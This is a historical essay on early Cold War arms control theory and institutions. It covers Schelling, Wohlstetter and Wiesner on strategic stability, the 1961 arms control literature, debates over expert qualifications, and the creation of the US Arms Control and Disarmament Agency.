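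Schelling also proposed that the two sides exchange information about how many missiles they had. Suppose that each side feels safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. If both know the true numbers, they can stop at a modest level. To extend Schelling's example, suppose instead that each side fears the other may have three times as many missiles as it can see. Each then needs more than one and a half times the visible number to feel safe. If both build to that standard, neither can stop. The difficulty, as Schelling recognised, is that evidence of how many missiles a country has may also reveal where they are.

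### In a crisis, and after war has begun

Some of Schelling's most original proposals were for moments when arms control seemed to have failed. During a false alarm, each government would need to reassure the other within hours, so it should know in advance whom to contact and what evidence would be convincing. He suggested stationing Russian observers around the United States beforehand, since there would be no time to choose, brief and transport them once an alarm had started. They would have reliable ways to report home and could confirm that the Americans were not preparing an attack.

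In a severe crisis, the two governments might suddenly want drastic limits on their forces as an alternative to striking first. Schelling called this "preventive arms control" and wanted them to prepare procedures and equipment for it. His observers would only have had to help a government that really was peaceful prove it, which was a simpler task than giving warning of an attack, as the inspectors discussed at the 1958 conference were supposed to do.

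He also asked how a nuclear war could end before both sides ran out of weapons. A government that started a war by mistake might want to surrender, but an enemy that would not trust it even to keep a test ban would need proof that it had given up its missiles. Both sides would need ways to communicate and inspect during the war, and forces able to supervise a truce. The losing side might have to keep a few retaliatory weapons to hold the winner to its promises. Sparing the enemy's cities at first would also make sense, since a government with nothing left to lose has little reason to negotiate.

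Schelling acknowledged the danger of suggesting to the Russians that an attack on the United States might not be catastrophic for both countries. If they believed a nuclear war could remain limited, they might be more willing to risk one. But without preparations for stopping a nuclear war, even one that began by accident would probably continue to the end. He did not resolve this dilemma and presented it as a subject for study.

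### Wiesner's other kind of stability

Wohlstetter and Schelling were mainly concerned with whether either side had a reason to strike at a given moment. Wiesner was also concerned with how the forces would change over the years. CISAC's abstract of Wilson's talk links this concern to Wiesner's training in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and calls his method "dynamic feedback". A thermostat, the usual example of feedback, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the desired temperature and turns the heating up or down.

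Two countries can have one kind of stability without the other. If both add well-protected submarines every year, neither has a reason to attack, but the arms race continues. If they instead cut their forces to ten exposed bombers each and stop building, the arms race ends, but the next crisis could be very dangerous.

A simple calculation shows what Wiesner hoped to change. Suppose each country wants 100 missiles plus half as many as the other has. Both can stop at 200, because half of 200 plus 100 is 200. If each wants 100 plus 1.1 times the other's number, no level satisfies both. An agreement that makes each side react less strongly can therefore turn an endless race into one that stops. Strategists knew this kind of mathematics too. The reading list for Schelling's 1960 seminar, which Collier reproduces, included an article on Lewis Richardson's equations for arms races.

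In his Daedalus essay, Wiesner applied this reasoning to a treaty. The matters he listed for governments to settle at the start included how to adjust both forces and inspection later. He thought a comprehensive plan might be easier to negotiate than a series of small measures. If governments agreed on the final goal, no single step would have to be perfectly balanced, since none would be permanent. Schelling largely agreed about the bargaining. He thought the more measures a package contained, the more their advantages to one side or the other would cancel out.

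Wiesner and Schelling disagreed about the final goal. Wiesner saw deterrence as a stage on the way to total disarmament under an international security force. Schelling replied, in effect, that disarmed countries could start a new arms race, and that a small lead would matter more when both sides had few weapons. He also asked whether an international force might itself be vulnerable to surprise attack, or too divided to act.

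Control engineers know that feedback also works badly when measurements are late or wrong. A thermostat with a slow or faulty thermometer makes the room too hot and then too cold. Governments took years to build missiles and often relied on poor estimates of what the other side had, so they could easily respond to a threat that did not exist. Wiesner had seen this happen in American intelligence, and he relied on inspection to provide better measurements.

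### Where the idea of stability came from

In *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, Wilson (2019) traces Schelling's idea of stability to macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. Strategists and historians had long believed that the idea followed naturally from the facts about nuclear weapons. Schelling had been a government economist, and in Keynesian economics a "multiplier" measures how much a change in spending changes total income. If people spend four fifths of any extra income, a dollar of new investment eventually raises total income by five dollars, because each person's spending becomes someone else's income. If they spent all of it, the total would grow without limit. Schelling's study of surprise attack had the same structure, with each government's fear adding to the other's.

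In his book on the arms controllers, Wilson goes further and calls stability a metaphor from fields that had "nothing to do with the study of strategy". Economics and cybernetics clearly supplied much of the vocabulary and some of the models, but the problem was older. In 1950 the State Department official Paul Nitze warned that once the Soviet Union could cripple American forces in a surprise attack, it might be tempted to do so. Wohlstetter reached his "stable equilibrium" by studying air bases. Historians still disagree about whether he, Schelling or Brodie had the idea first, and about how closely it was tied at first to protecting retaliatory forces, which Wohlstetter stressed more than the other two did. Wilson's account therefore explains the form the theory took better than it explains why people needed one.

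Wohlstetter used the borrowed word "stability" to argue for better-protected forces, Schelling for reciprocal restraint and Wiesner for large reductions. This flexibility helped people with very different aims work together, but it also made the word a poor guide to particular decisions. Schelling showed in Daedalus that the same reconnaissance satellite could be stabilising if it gave warning of an attack and destabilising if it found targets for one. Experts might disagree about which effect it would have, and the right answer could change within a year.

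Strategic stability remained loosely defined. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) observes that it has for decades been presented as both the goal and the great achievement of American nuclear policy. In an interview on the podcast Horns of Dilemma, *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (2026), he argued that people often invoke the term without defining it clearly.

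### Accidents, politics and unfamiliar opponents

In the two-country game, an accident matters because it makes an attack look more likely. A false alarm that raised the apparent risk of attack to 50 per cent would lead a government with exposed forces to go to war, while one with protected forces would wait. Protecting forces therefore makes war after a false alarm less likely, but the game leaves out accidents that involve no government decision, such as an unauthorised launch. Wohlstetter admitted that some protective measures made accidents more likely. Bombers on high alert are harder to destroy on the ground, but more of them can crash with bombs aboard, and dispersed weapons are harder to control. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had been more explicit in print than analysts about how an accidental war might start.

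The game also treats each country as a single player, so it can miss cases like LeMay's reported plan to strike first whatever the official policy. Schelling conceded that it was too much to expect the Defense Department, the foreign service and a divided Congress to produce one coherent philosophy and convey it to a suspicious enemy. Alliances complicated matters further. Wohlstetter considered the Thor missiles in Europe vulnerable and provocative, but he recognised that the government had sent them partly to reassure frightened allies. In Horns of a Dilemma's summary of Gavin's argument, political constraints likewise played a large part in driving the American nuclear posture.

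A deeper problem with stability was that it could make the American promise to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, harder to believe. If both sides' forces were so well protected that neither would ever strike first, Moscow had little reason to believe that Washington would do so for West Berlin. Schelling dealt with such threats in his writings on coercion. "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of his 1960 book, argues that a country can put pressure on an opponent by creating a risk of war that neither fully controls. His arms control proposals were meant to reduce that same risk. Gavin sees a contradiction here that is hard to avoid, because the safer a crisis is, the less a government can gain by threatening to let it get out of control.

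The models' greatest weakness was that the founders had to guess how Soviet leaders valued each outcome. If a successful first strike were worth +10 instead of −20 in the game with exposed forces, striking would always be the better choice, however peaceful the other side seemed. In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, Field (2014) argues that anyone who consistently applies game theory's usual behavioural assumptions should expect nuclear adversaries to fight. In his view, Schelling's best insights depended on recognising the limits of those assumptions.

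Protected forces make some wrong guesses less dangerous. Suppose that a government faces a revolt and expects to lose 30 if both sides wait. With exposed forces, it would do better to strike no matter what it expected its opponent to do. With protected forces, it would wait unless it thought the chance of being attacked was above 91 per cent. But no arrangement of missiles can deter leaders who do not mind the punishment. Criminologists had similarly long argued about whether offenders weigh the likely punishment against the gain. In 1946 William Borden, a law student who later advised Congress on atomic energy, doubted that fear would restrain a dictator when it failed to restrain pickpockets.

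Better knowledge of the Soviet Union might have narrowed the range of guesses, but the strategists' training included little of it. Schelling's reading list was full of game theory, weapons analysis and military economics, and judging by the titles, none of the works was mainly about Soviet politics or history. He admitted in Daedalus that Americans could not evaluate well how their opponents reasoned, and that nobody knew whether the Russians wanted any accommodation beyond the tacit restraints already in place. The Soviet government's secrecy at the surprise attack conference about its missile bases was one clue that it also cared about protecting its retaliatory force, even if it preferred hiding missiles to discussing them.

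## The books of 1961 and the dispute over who was qualified

In 1960 Wiesner complained that the Boston discussion groups had almost nothing to read. In 1961 American publishers brought out at least seven books on arms control. *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962), an article in the journal *World Politics*, reviewed three of them: Brennan's collection, Henkin's, and a study by Hedley Bull, a young Australian who taught international relations in London. The table also lists the two that came out of the summer study.

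| Book | Author or editor | Sponsor | Kind of book |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategy and Arms Control* | Thomas Schelling, economist, and Morton Halperin, political scientist | Twentieth Century Fund and Harvard's Center for International Affairs | Overview of the whole subject |
| *Arms Reduction: Program and Issues* | David Frisch, physicist | Twentieth Century Fund | Edited papers with diagrams, 162 pages |
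| *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security* | Donald Brennan, mathematician | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Enlarged *Daedalus* issue, 475 pages, $6.00 |
| *The Control of the Arms Race* | Hedley Bull, international relations | Institute for Strategic Studies, London | Study by one author, 215 pages, $3.95 |
| *Arms Control: Issues for the Public* | Louis Henkin, lawyer | American Assembly, a Columbia University programme of citizens' conferences | Collection for general readers, 207 pages, $3.50 |

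### What the books argued

Schelling and Halperin described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy that people still understood only vaguely. They argued that potential enemies also have interests in common, and from this they drew three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls this the most widely used definition of the subject.

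*The Future of Arms Control*, published the same year in an operations research journal, acknowledged that by some measures arms control in this sense might not lower the level of armament.

The three aims can also conflict. A missile submarine costs far more than a missile in the open, but it makes war less likely. To take an invented example, suppose the chance of war is 2 per cent a year and a war would kill 50 million people, so the expected loss is one million lives a year. A policy that halved the chance of war but tripled the deaths would raise the expected loss to 1.5 million. Even if they agreed on these numbers, someone who mainly wants to prevent war would accept the policy, while someone who wants to save as many lives as possible would reject it.

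Other definitions from the same two years had different emphases. Kissinger wanted both sides to build retaliatory forces that nobody could destroy, and he made stability the primary goal of any arms control scheme. Brennan, as Arms Control Wonk quotes him, proposed testing whether arms control reduces the hazards of existing policy by more than the risk that the controls themselves introduce. An agreement that cuts the yearly chance of war from 2 per cent to 1 per cent passes if hidden weapons add half a percentage point, but fails if they add one and a half. The test was sensible but very hard to apply, because nobody knew how to estimate either figure.

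Bull defined arms control as "cooperation between antagonistic pairs of states in the military field". He added that this cooperation might serve only the two states or a wider group. The distinction mattered more in London than in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because an agreement that made the United States and the Soviet Union safer from each other might do little for their allies. Bull also thought that political quarrels drove arms races at least as much as the reverse, so no arrangement of weapons could guarantee peace by itself.

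In February 1962 the Soviet writer S. Yefimov criticised Brennan's volume in the journal *International Affairs* as generally opposed to disarmament. This was unfair to contributors Feld, Wiesner, Sohn and Fromm, who all wanted disarmament in some form, but it was a reasonable description of Schelling's chapter and of a definition of arms control under which more missiles could count as progress.

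### Two books from one summer study

The Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation in New York, published both books from the summer study. The physicist David Frisch, who had also served on Feld's technical working group, edited *Arms Reduction*. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control*. The contrast between the books is not enough to show that physicists as a group wanted to reduce the number of weapons while strategists wanted to make them safer.

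This is partly true. Feld and Wiesner did want deep cuts, and Schelling doubted that total disarmament would be stable. But a man's training was a better guide to his subject than to the policies he favored, and there were many exceptions. Teller, a physicist, wanted to go on testing bombs. Kahn, who had also trained as a physicist, wrote about how a country might survive a nuclear war. Sohn, a lawyer, drafted plans for complete disarmament. Brennan, a mathematician, helped Schelling and Halperin with their book.

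The two books also had different purposes. *Arms reduction* collected papers based on the summer's discussions, so it could leave disagreements unresolved. Schelling and Halperin were writing a primer, which needed one consistent argument. That consistency probably explains much of the primer's later success, since a teacher or an official could learn the subject from it without first working out how twenty authors' views fitted together.

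It also reached officials within weeks of Kennedy's inauguration, and several of them already knew its chapters from the Harvard–MIT seminar. In 1970 The Harvard Crimson reported two further claims by Schelling about his circle's influence. He said people from Harvard's Center had contacted key members of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's staff, and that this had helped hold back an American missile defence system. He also said that, at the Center's prodding, Rostow and Rowen had persuaded an American negotiator to propose the "hot line", a direct link between Washington and Moscow.

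Schelling was not a neutral source on his own influence. Still, in both stories the ideas spread through people who knew each other, and a book alone would not have spread them. The Crimson's writer accepted the claims but took a hostile view of them, arguing that the Center's work had stayed within the limits of American arms policy and had served it.

### Wohlstetter's charge against the scientists

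This access made it important to know who was qualified to advise. In lectures at Harvard in late 1960, the English novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow warned that a "handful of men in secret" were making choices that could decide whether everyone else lived or died. Time reported that he wanted more scientists in government so that hunches and political intuition would count for less.

Wohlstetter thought that scientists had hunches too. In "Scientists, Seers and Strategy" (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1963), he charged that eminent physicists were passing off political and military judgments as technical ones. In *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, Zarate and Sokolski (2009) summarise his complaint that some distinguished scientists relied less on scientific method than on their own scientific authority when they argued about strategy.

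The test ban is a good case for examining the charge. Suppose a monitoring network has a 30 per cent chance of catching any one secret test, and a government needs ten tests to develop a new weapon. The chance of catching it at least once would then be 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97 per cent. A seismologist can estimate the 30 per cent figure, and a weapons designer can say whether ten tests are enough. But neither has special knowledge of whether a 97 per cent risk would deter the Soviet leaders, what the United States should do after catching them, or whether the remaining danger is worse than another decade of open testing. A physicist who declares the ban "technically sound" has implicitly answered all of these questions.

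Wohlstetter wanted teams drawn from several disciplines to work on such problems together and state their assumptions openly. His model was the study of bomber bases that he had led at RAND in the early 1950s. He had studied mathematical logic and then worked in manufacturing, and his team included two economists and an aeronautical engineer. It also consulted airmen, physicists and geographers. The Air Force planned to send its bombers in a crisis from about 30 bases at home to roughly 70 installations overseas. The team compared this plan with others by the distance from each base to the targets, the best points of entry into Soviet territory, the sources of supply, and the Soviet airfields from which an attack might come.

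The team could not remove the uncertainty in its figures, so Wohlstetter used a method that kept some of it from affecting which plan won. Wherever a number was in doubt, the analyst chose the value that favoured the plan he expected to lose. If that plan still came out far behind, the doubtful numbers could not be the reason. By this test, the Air Force's own plan was much more expensive and more exposed to attack than a system that relied mainly on bases in the United States.

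This answers arguments from authority, because a critic can check each assumption without knowing who made it. But it works best when everyone agrees on what to measure, such as bombers surviving per dollar. No such measure existed for the test ban, where one side feared secret Soviet tests and the other feared an endless arms race. Wohlstetter also did not always meet his own standard, since he had little more evidence than the physicists about what Soviet leaders would risk.

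He was more consistent about predictions of doom. In another 1963 article, which Zarate and Sokolski quote, he told readers to be very sceptical of sweeping forecasts "tied to a prescription". He gave one example from each side: that the Russians would destroy America unless America destroyed them first, and that the world must disarm or face annihilation.

### What the scientists could answer

Several scientists had conceded much of Wohlstetter's point before he made it. York and Fisk, for example, had said that a test ban was not a purely technical matter. His criticism therefore applies much more to Snow, who hoped that more scientists would mean less intuition, than to the men who had been to Geneva.

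Wiesner's practical defence was that nobody else was doing the work. That was largely true in 1958, but the argument was weaker by 1963, when some strategists in Cambridge, in California and in the government did little else.

A better defence, made in an essay on scientists as advisers in Air & Space Forces Magazine, was that although a scientist has no special political insight, separating the scientific from the political elements of the great problems was both impossible and undesirable. The surprise attack conference supports this view, since its American delegates went to discuss only technical questions and came home wanting limits on forces. If scientists had to keep silent about politics, they could not have reported that conclusion, which was the most useful thing they had learned.

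Some scientists in turn questioned the civilian strategists' qualifications. Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who was chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, warned in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1962 that calculation could not replace military judgment, because what matters most in war often cannot be measured. The rivalry continued into the 1980s, when Zuckerman complained about *Counsels of War*, a history of America's nuclear advisers. Its author replied in *The New York Review of Books* that Zuckerman's real quarrel was with the civilian strategists, who he felt had received more attention than "pragmatic scientists" and more than they deserved.

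### The same charge against the strategists

The political scientist Philip Green made the most detailed case against the strategists' credentials. In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay for the magazine *Dissent*, he argued that they used the language of science to describe policies they had already chosen. Their expertise, he wrote, was "inextricably bound up with a specific political posture" towards the Cold War.

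Green's best example was one of Schelling's experiments. Two people who could not communicate each divided $100 into two piles, one for each of them, and they received the money only if their divisions matched. They often succeeded, usually by choosing the obvious 50–50 split. Schelling suggested that hostile governments might find limits in the same way, with "no nuclear weapons" as the equivalent of an even split. Green objected that the players shared a culture, had little or nothing at stake and did not dislike each other. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch induced something like real hostility in similar experiments, his tentative conclusions were the opposite of Schelling's.

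This is a good objection about evidence. Schelling's experiment shows that people can coordinate without talking when they want to, but not whether enemies will. The three-year halt in nuclear testing was better evidence, but it was a single case, and the two governments had been talking throughout.

Green was harsher on Kahn, whose figures for the dead in a "likely" nuclear attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million in different places, with no stated reason for choosing one over another. The toll would depend on the targets and the shelters, so a wide range is not itself a fault, but readers who cannot tell why Kahn picked a number cannot check his conclusion. Wohlstetter made the same complaint about the physicists.

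Green went too far when he concluded that nothing in the strategic debate except secret information was beyond a competent intellectual. Any intelligent person could follow the finished bomber study, but few could have produced it, and nobody had before 1951.

A critic in The New York Review of Books extended the attack in April 1967, arguing that the strategists did not know much more about war and its prevention than the generals did. His worst example came from Brodie, who had suggested in a footnote that "imaginative use" of special nuclear weapons might have gone far towards defeating the guerrillas in Vietnam. Brodie had trained in political science, so it is hard to blame the suggestion on economists' or physicists' ignorance of politics.

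### Horowitz and the question of accountability

In May 1963, the Harvard Crimson's *Two Professors Called Militarists* reported on a pamphlet from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. Its author, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, named Kissinger, Schelling and Kahn as leaders of a group of "civilian militarists". He charged that politicians had handed questions of peace and war to experts who answered to no political group.

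Horowitz thought the strategists reasoned carefully about how to fight a war but could not see how to use reason to prevent one. He said his objection was not a moral one. If they fed their data into a computer and found the best date to bomb the Soviet Union, he asked, "So what?", since the United States was not going to push the button anyway. In *War Game*, his book on the subject, he was also impatient with people who merely protested that war was no game. They had not said what the alternative was, or what would happen if the opponent became the better player.

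This described Schelling poorly, since much of his work was about how to keep two frightened governments from attacking each other. He was still answering the charge in 2005. According to Epicenter, he told the historian David Atkinson that year that he did not mind being called a Cold Warrior but had wanted deterrence to work "in both directions, so that there could be no war".

That reply answers the charge of militarism but not the charge of unaccountability, which would hold even if the strategists were right about everything. Members of the Harvard–MIT seminar who took office answered to an elected president, but the professors who went on advising them did not, and voters could not easily judge the advice because so much of the material was secret. The complaint extended beyond social scientists. Dissent's *The Peace Research Game* listed Teller alongside Kahn and Kissinger as "New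 Civilian Militarists," and neither Wiesner nor his colleagues on the President's Science Advisory Committee were elected.

### Fromm, Melman and the aim of disarmament

Fromm and Melman disagreed with the strategists about where arms control should lead. In his *Daedalus* essay Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament, but he did not expect either government to adopt it in full. He spent much of his effort on a more modest plan, drawing on the work of the psychologist Charles Osgood. The United States would no longer wait for a guaranteed Soviet concession before making its own. It would take limited steps by itself, such as halting tests, closing a military base or sharing scientific information, and larger steps could follow if the Soviet Union responded.

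Fromm argued as a psychoanalyst that people who feel threatened tend to confuse what an enemy could do with what it will probably do. Planners who prepared for every possible attack would never find a moment safe enough to begin showing restraint. Whether restraint on one side produces restraint on the other is a question of fact, and the record was mixed. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing. The Americans and the British kept testing until the autumn, and the Soviet Union resumed for a time before all three stopped.

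Fromm's method was closer to Schelling's than one would expect from their reputations. Both thought governments could restrain each other by example, without a treaty. But Schelling wanted to use such restraint to make two large retaliatory forces safer, while Fromm wanted to use it to start getting rid of them.

Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, had a different quarrel with the strategists. Feld's doubt about Melman's inspection study was whether Soviet citizens would really inform on their government, which better evidence could have settled. Melman also disagreed with Schelling, who asked in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1962 what would deter countries from rearming after total disarmament. Better evidence would not have settled that disagreement, because even perfect inspectors could only report that a country had begun to build bombs again, not stop it.

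*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces disputes of this sort to different beliefs about why wars happen. People who blame arms industries and the habits of mind they encourage tend to want disarmament. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability. People who blame particular aggressive governments want arms control to leave the more peaceful side with an advantage. Each view leads to a coherent policy, and scholars have not agreed on which is right, so an expert on missiles or earthquakes cannot use that expertise to choose among them.

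Brennan's later career shows that shared training did little to produce agreement. According to Arms Control Wonk, he broke with his colleagues when they strongly opposed missile defence. *The Purposes of Arms Control* places him among the Cold War thinkers who sought advantage through arms control.

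## The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1961 to 1963

Horowitz complained in 1963 that experts who answered to no political group were advising the government on nuclear war. By then arms control had its own government agency, the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). The Senate had to confirm its director, and Congress had to approve its budget. Senator Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota, who chaired the Senate's disarmament subcommittee, had introduced a bill in February 1960 to create a similar body, a "National Peace Agency".

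### Why Humphrey wanted an agency

In his Daedalus essay, Humphrey wrote that the State Department, which was mainly responsible for arms control policy, had "no funds or staff" to study the subject. Other agencies made technical studies when they needed them, with little coordination, and few people studied how an agreement would affect military strategy. In 1959 Humphrey tried four times to get money for such research, through the State, Defense, supplemental and foreign aid budgets. He failed each time, partly because the executive branch gave him practically no support.

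The government relied on temporary groups instead. Stassen had set up eight task forces on inspection and promised a detailed operating manual, but the task forces never published a report, and Humphrey saw little sign that they had influenced policy. In the autumn of 1959 the Secretary of State asked Charles Coolidge, a Boston lawyer, to review disarmament policy. His report arrived in January 1960, but the department found it useless and had to start again a few days before a meeting to coordinate policy with other governments.

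The permanent departments had conflicting interests. In April 1959 senior officials assigned the Atomic Energy Commission to study how to conceal nuclear tests and the Defense Department to improve their detection. The commission finished a series of experiments within the year. Two divisions of the Defense Department argued for months over which should run the detection work, called Project Vela, and research began only in 1960. This may help explain Teller's observation that concealment was advancing faster than detection. Humphrey quoted Fisk's view that nobody should expect these departments to carry the burden "both of maximizing and, simultaneously, minimizing arms".

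Deciding where in the government to put a new agency was harder. As a special assistant to the president, Stassen had direct access to Eisenhower, but he antagonised the State Department, and while he was abroad in 1957 Dulles persuaded the president to curtail Stassen's authority. The State Department took back responsibility for disarmament in 1958. It then had to work out almost every decision with four other agencies, and the negotiators in Geneva waited months for instructions on key proposals.

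Humphrey wanted to put the agency in the Executive Office of the President and leave negotiations to the State Department. The agency would do research and coordinate policy. It would study military, technical and economic questions together, partly because inspectors might be able to use the same methods for several agreements.

Eisenhower's government created the US Disarmament Administration in 1960. Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, describes it as effectively a bureau of the State Department and a political response to Kennedy, who was accusing Eisenhower of neglecting arms control. Kennedy had proposed an "Arms Control Research Institute" in March 1960.

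### McCloy's bill in Congress

After taking office, Kennedy asked John McCloy, an elder statesman with ties to both parties, to study how the government should organise its work on disarmament. The study took five months. George Bunn, a lawyer on McCloy's staff, drafted the legislation, according to a comment by Bunn's son Matthew on Krepon's *ACDA*, an article on the agency's history.

Kennedy sent the bill to Congress on 29 June 1961. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1961), he said that the director would have direct access to the president and would attend every National Security Council meeting on disarmament. But the director would also work under the Secretary of State, and would have to tell the Secretary what he advised the president and when. Kennedy was trying to give the director the access that Stassen had had while avoiding similar quarrels.

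The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held its hearings, *Disarmament Agency* (1961), from 14 to 16 August. Krepon quotes Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, warning Congress that the agency could attract "a wide variety of screwballs" and become known as "a sort of bureau of beatniks". Krepon describes this as testimony against the agency, but it could also have been advice about hiring, since Lovett said it would be "a great pity" if a new agency got such a reputation. Lovett soon joined the agency's advisory committee, which Krepon says was meant to reassure sceptics.

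McCloy's staff lobbied hard for the bill. The Federation of American Scientists reported in October 1961 that Bunn, McCloy's deputy Adrian Fisher, Betty Goetz and a colleague had talked to every member of Congress who mattered to it. They took the members' doubts back to the office and returned with answers. McCloy himself went to the Senate Republican Policy Committee, which the Federation considered an extraordinary step. Goetz, whom Holton had thanked for her help at the May 1960 conference, had also helped Humphrey with his essay.

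The Senate passed the bill on 8 September, a week after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. Muskie (1961), in *Creation of U.S. Agency for Arms Control and Disarmament*, blamed the lack of progress mainly on Soviet resistance to controls, but added that American delegations had often been disorganised and poorly prepared. Before the bill passed, Senator Barry Goldwater proposed an amendment to remove the agency's authority to conduct, support or coordinate studies. This would have left the agency much like the State Department office that Humphrey had described, with responsibility for policy but no means of studying it. The amendment failed by 43 votes to 46, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 177* (1961).

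The House of Representatives wanted a largely independent director, while the Senate wanted an under secretary of state to run the agency. Under the compromise, the director advised both the president and the secretary of state but worked under the secretary's direction. Kennedy signed the bill in New York on 26 September, the day after he presented a new American disarmament plan to the United Nations. In his *Remarks in New York City Upon Signing Bill* (1961), he named as director William Foster, who had led the American delegation at the surprise attack conference, and pointed out that Foster was a Republican.

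### What the law provided

The *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961), Public Law 87-297, defined "arms control" and "disarmament" identically, as the "identification, verification, inspection, limitation, control, reduction, or elimination" of armed forces and armaments under international agreement. Congress thus avoided choosing between people who wanted fewer weapons and people who wanted safer ones. But the definition left out tacit restraint, such as the three-year halt in nuclear testing.

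The section on research was more generous. It listed thirteen subjects, which between them covered most of the topics in Daedalus:

- the detection of weapons and weapons tests
- the use of national budgets to estimate military spending
- the training of inspectors
- the danger of war by accident, miscalculation or surprise attack
- the economic effects of disarmament
- the legal, social and psychological factors in preventing war

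The director could pay universities, companies or individuals to do this research. He also had to coordinate arms control research throughout the government.

The director's position was also a compromise. He had "primary responsibility within the Government" for arms control and disarmament, but under the Secretary of State. Unlike Humphrey's proposed agency, ACDA could conduct negotiations, also under the Secretary's direction. The president could set up procedures for settling disputes between the director and other departments, and for hearing the director's recommendations when a major dispute remained. This gave the director a way to appeal to the president, but no power over the Defense Department.

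A General Advisory Committee of up to fifteen members would meet at least twice a year and could advise the president directly. The president appointed its members with the Senate's consent, and McCloy became chairman.

The agency's employees, consultants and advisers needed a full background investigation before they could start work, and contractors needed one before they could see secrets. The standards had to be at least as strict as those of the government's most security-conscious agencies. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an investigation could cost $800 a person and take two to nine months. Congress dropped a phrase that would have required investigations even for contractors who saw nothing secret. Under that rule, clearing seven people for a $5,000 contract could have cost more than the contract itself. The remaining rules still made it hard to bring in a professor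 at short notice, such as for a summer study.

In section 33, Congress also prohibited any action that would oblige the United States to disarm, or to reduce or limit its forces, except through a treaty or a further act of Congress. The clause covered only obligations, so a president could still decline to build or test a weapon as a matter of policy. Section 33 therefore did not restrict the tacit measures that the law's definition left out.

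### Bureaus and budgets

Fisher, a former general counsel of the Atomic Energy Commission, became Foster's deputy. The diplomats of the Disarmament Administration moved to the new agency, and Goodby writes that most of the State Department's test ban advocates left with them. Foster also recruited a strong team of scientists, which the State Department had lacked.

The agency divided the subject much as the founders had, with a bureau for each kind of work:

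- **Science and Technology**, under Franklin Long, a chemist from Cornell University, worked on inspection instruments and on limits to missiles.
- **International Relations**, under Jacob Beam, an ambassador who specialised in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, handled negotiations and political research.
- **Weapons Evaluation and Control** studied how agreements would affect military forces.
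- **Economics** studied the effects of disarmament on industry and employment.

The agency also had a legal office, with Bunn as general counsel. In 1962 the agency set up a Research Council, on which the heads of the bureaus and main offices reviewed proposals for outside research. The head of the science bureau was its first chairman. Arms controllers from different disciplines, who had previously met at conferences and seminars, now had to agree on how to spend a budget.

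That budget was small at first. Congress had authorised $10 million with no time limit. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1963) reported that the agency received $1.83 million for the fiscal year ending in June 1962, including $831,000 transferred from the State Department, and $6.5 million for the following year. The agency planned to ask for $15 million for the year after that, including $11 million for research.

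The agency was slow to start spending. It had not yet awarded a research contract when Kennedy sent Congress its first annual report, which also described the work of its predecessors, on 1 February 1962 (*Message to the Congress Transmitting First Annual Report*, 1962). It awarded the first contract on 26 February. In the summer of 1962 the agency was still committing less than $80,000 a month, but by the spring of 1963 the figure was about $1 million.

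The senators accepted that a new agency needed time to get organised, but they did not want it to rush to spend money at the end of every year. They recommended that the agency commit no more than a fifth of its annual funds in the final month. The agency had asked for authority to receive whatever sums were necessary, but the committee recommended a total of $20 million over two years. This averaged $10 million a year, two thirds of what the agency planned to request for the first year.

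### Contracts and field tests

The Foreign Relations Committee's list of contracts shows how the bureaus used outside experts. These are nine of the larger contracts and grants the agency signed in fiscal year 1963.

| Bureau | Subject | Contractor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology | Inspecting a ban on weapons in space and limits on missile flight tests | Sylvania | $354,000 |
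| Science and Technology | Combining methods to monitor missile numbers and production | Bendix | $218,500 |
| Science and Technology | Inspecting limits on missile and military space research | Aerospace | $217,700 |
| Weapons Evaluation and Control | Arms control and the military situation in Europe | Stanford Research Institute | $267,688 |
| Weapons Evaluation and Control | Checking the ground forces and battlefield nuclear weapons that countries keep | Sylvania | $202,000 |
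| Weapons Evaluation and Control | Effects of agreements on ground forces | Research Analysis Corporation | $177,300 |
| International Relations | Regional arms control in developing areas | MIT | $145,000 |
| International Relations | Arms control and international communism | MIT | $65,000 |
| International Relations | How weapons and political systems affect each other | Rutgers University | $40,000 |

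Universities mostly did the political research, while companies and specialised research organisations did the much more expensive technical and military work. Sylvania, Bendix, Raytheon and Aerospace together received at least $1.1 million of the $2.2 million in signed contracts and grants, and MIT and Rutgers received $250,000. The legal office paid for studies of how to respond to violations and of international peacekeeping. The smallest listed award was $1,500, for a study of the non-military side of CENTO, a Middle Eastern alliance.

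Several projects took up ideas from 1960. Raytheon studied "progressive zonal disarmament", which was related to Sohn's plan to open a country to inspectors one region at a time. The agency planned to award grants the following year to study Feld's nonphysical inspection. It was also negotiating with RAND for a study of how agreements would affect strategic nuclear forces, and with Columbia University for a summer study of Soviet attitudes. The field had known much more about missiles than about Soviet politics, and the Soviet studies helped a little to correct this.

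According to an administrative history that the agency compiled at the end of the Johnson administration, it chose defence contractors because they already had the necessary data and expertise from earlier government work, mostly for the Defense Department. Without that data, technical research would have been too expensive. But companies that depended on military orders were now studying how to limit weapons. This gives some support to Wilson's criticism of the field's links with weapons contractors, although it does not show that the contractors slanted their results.

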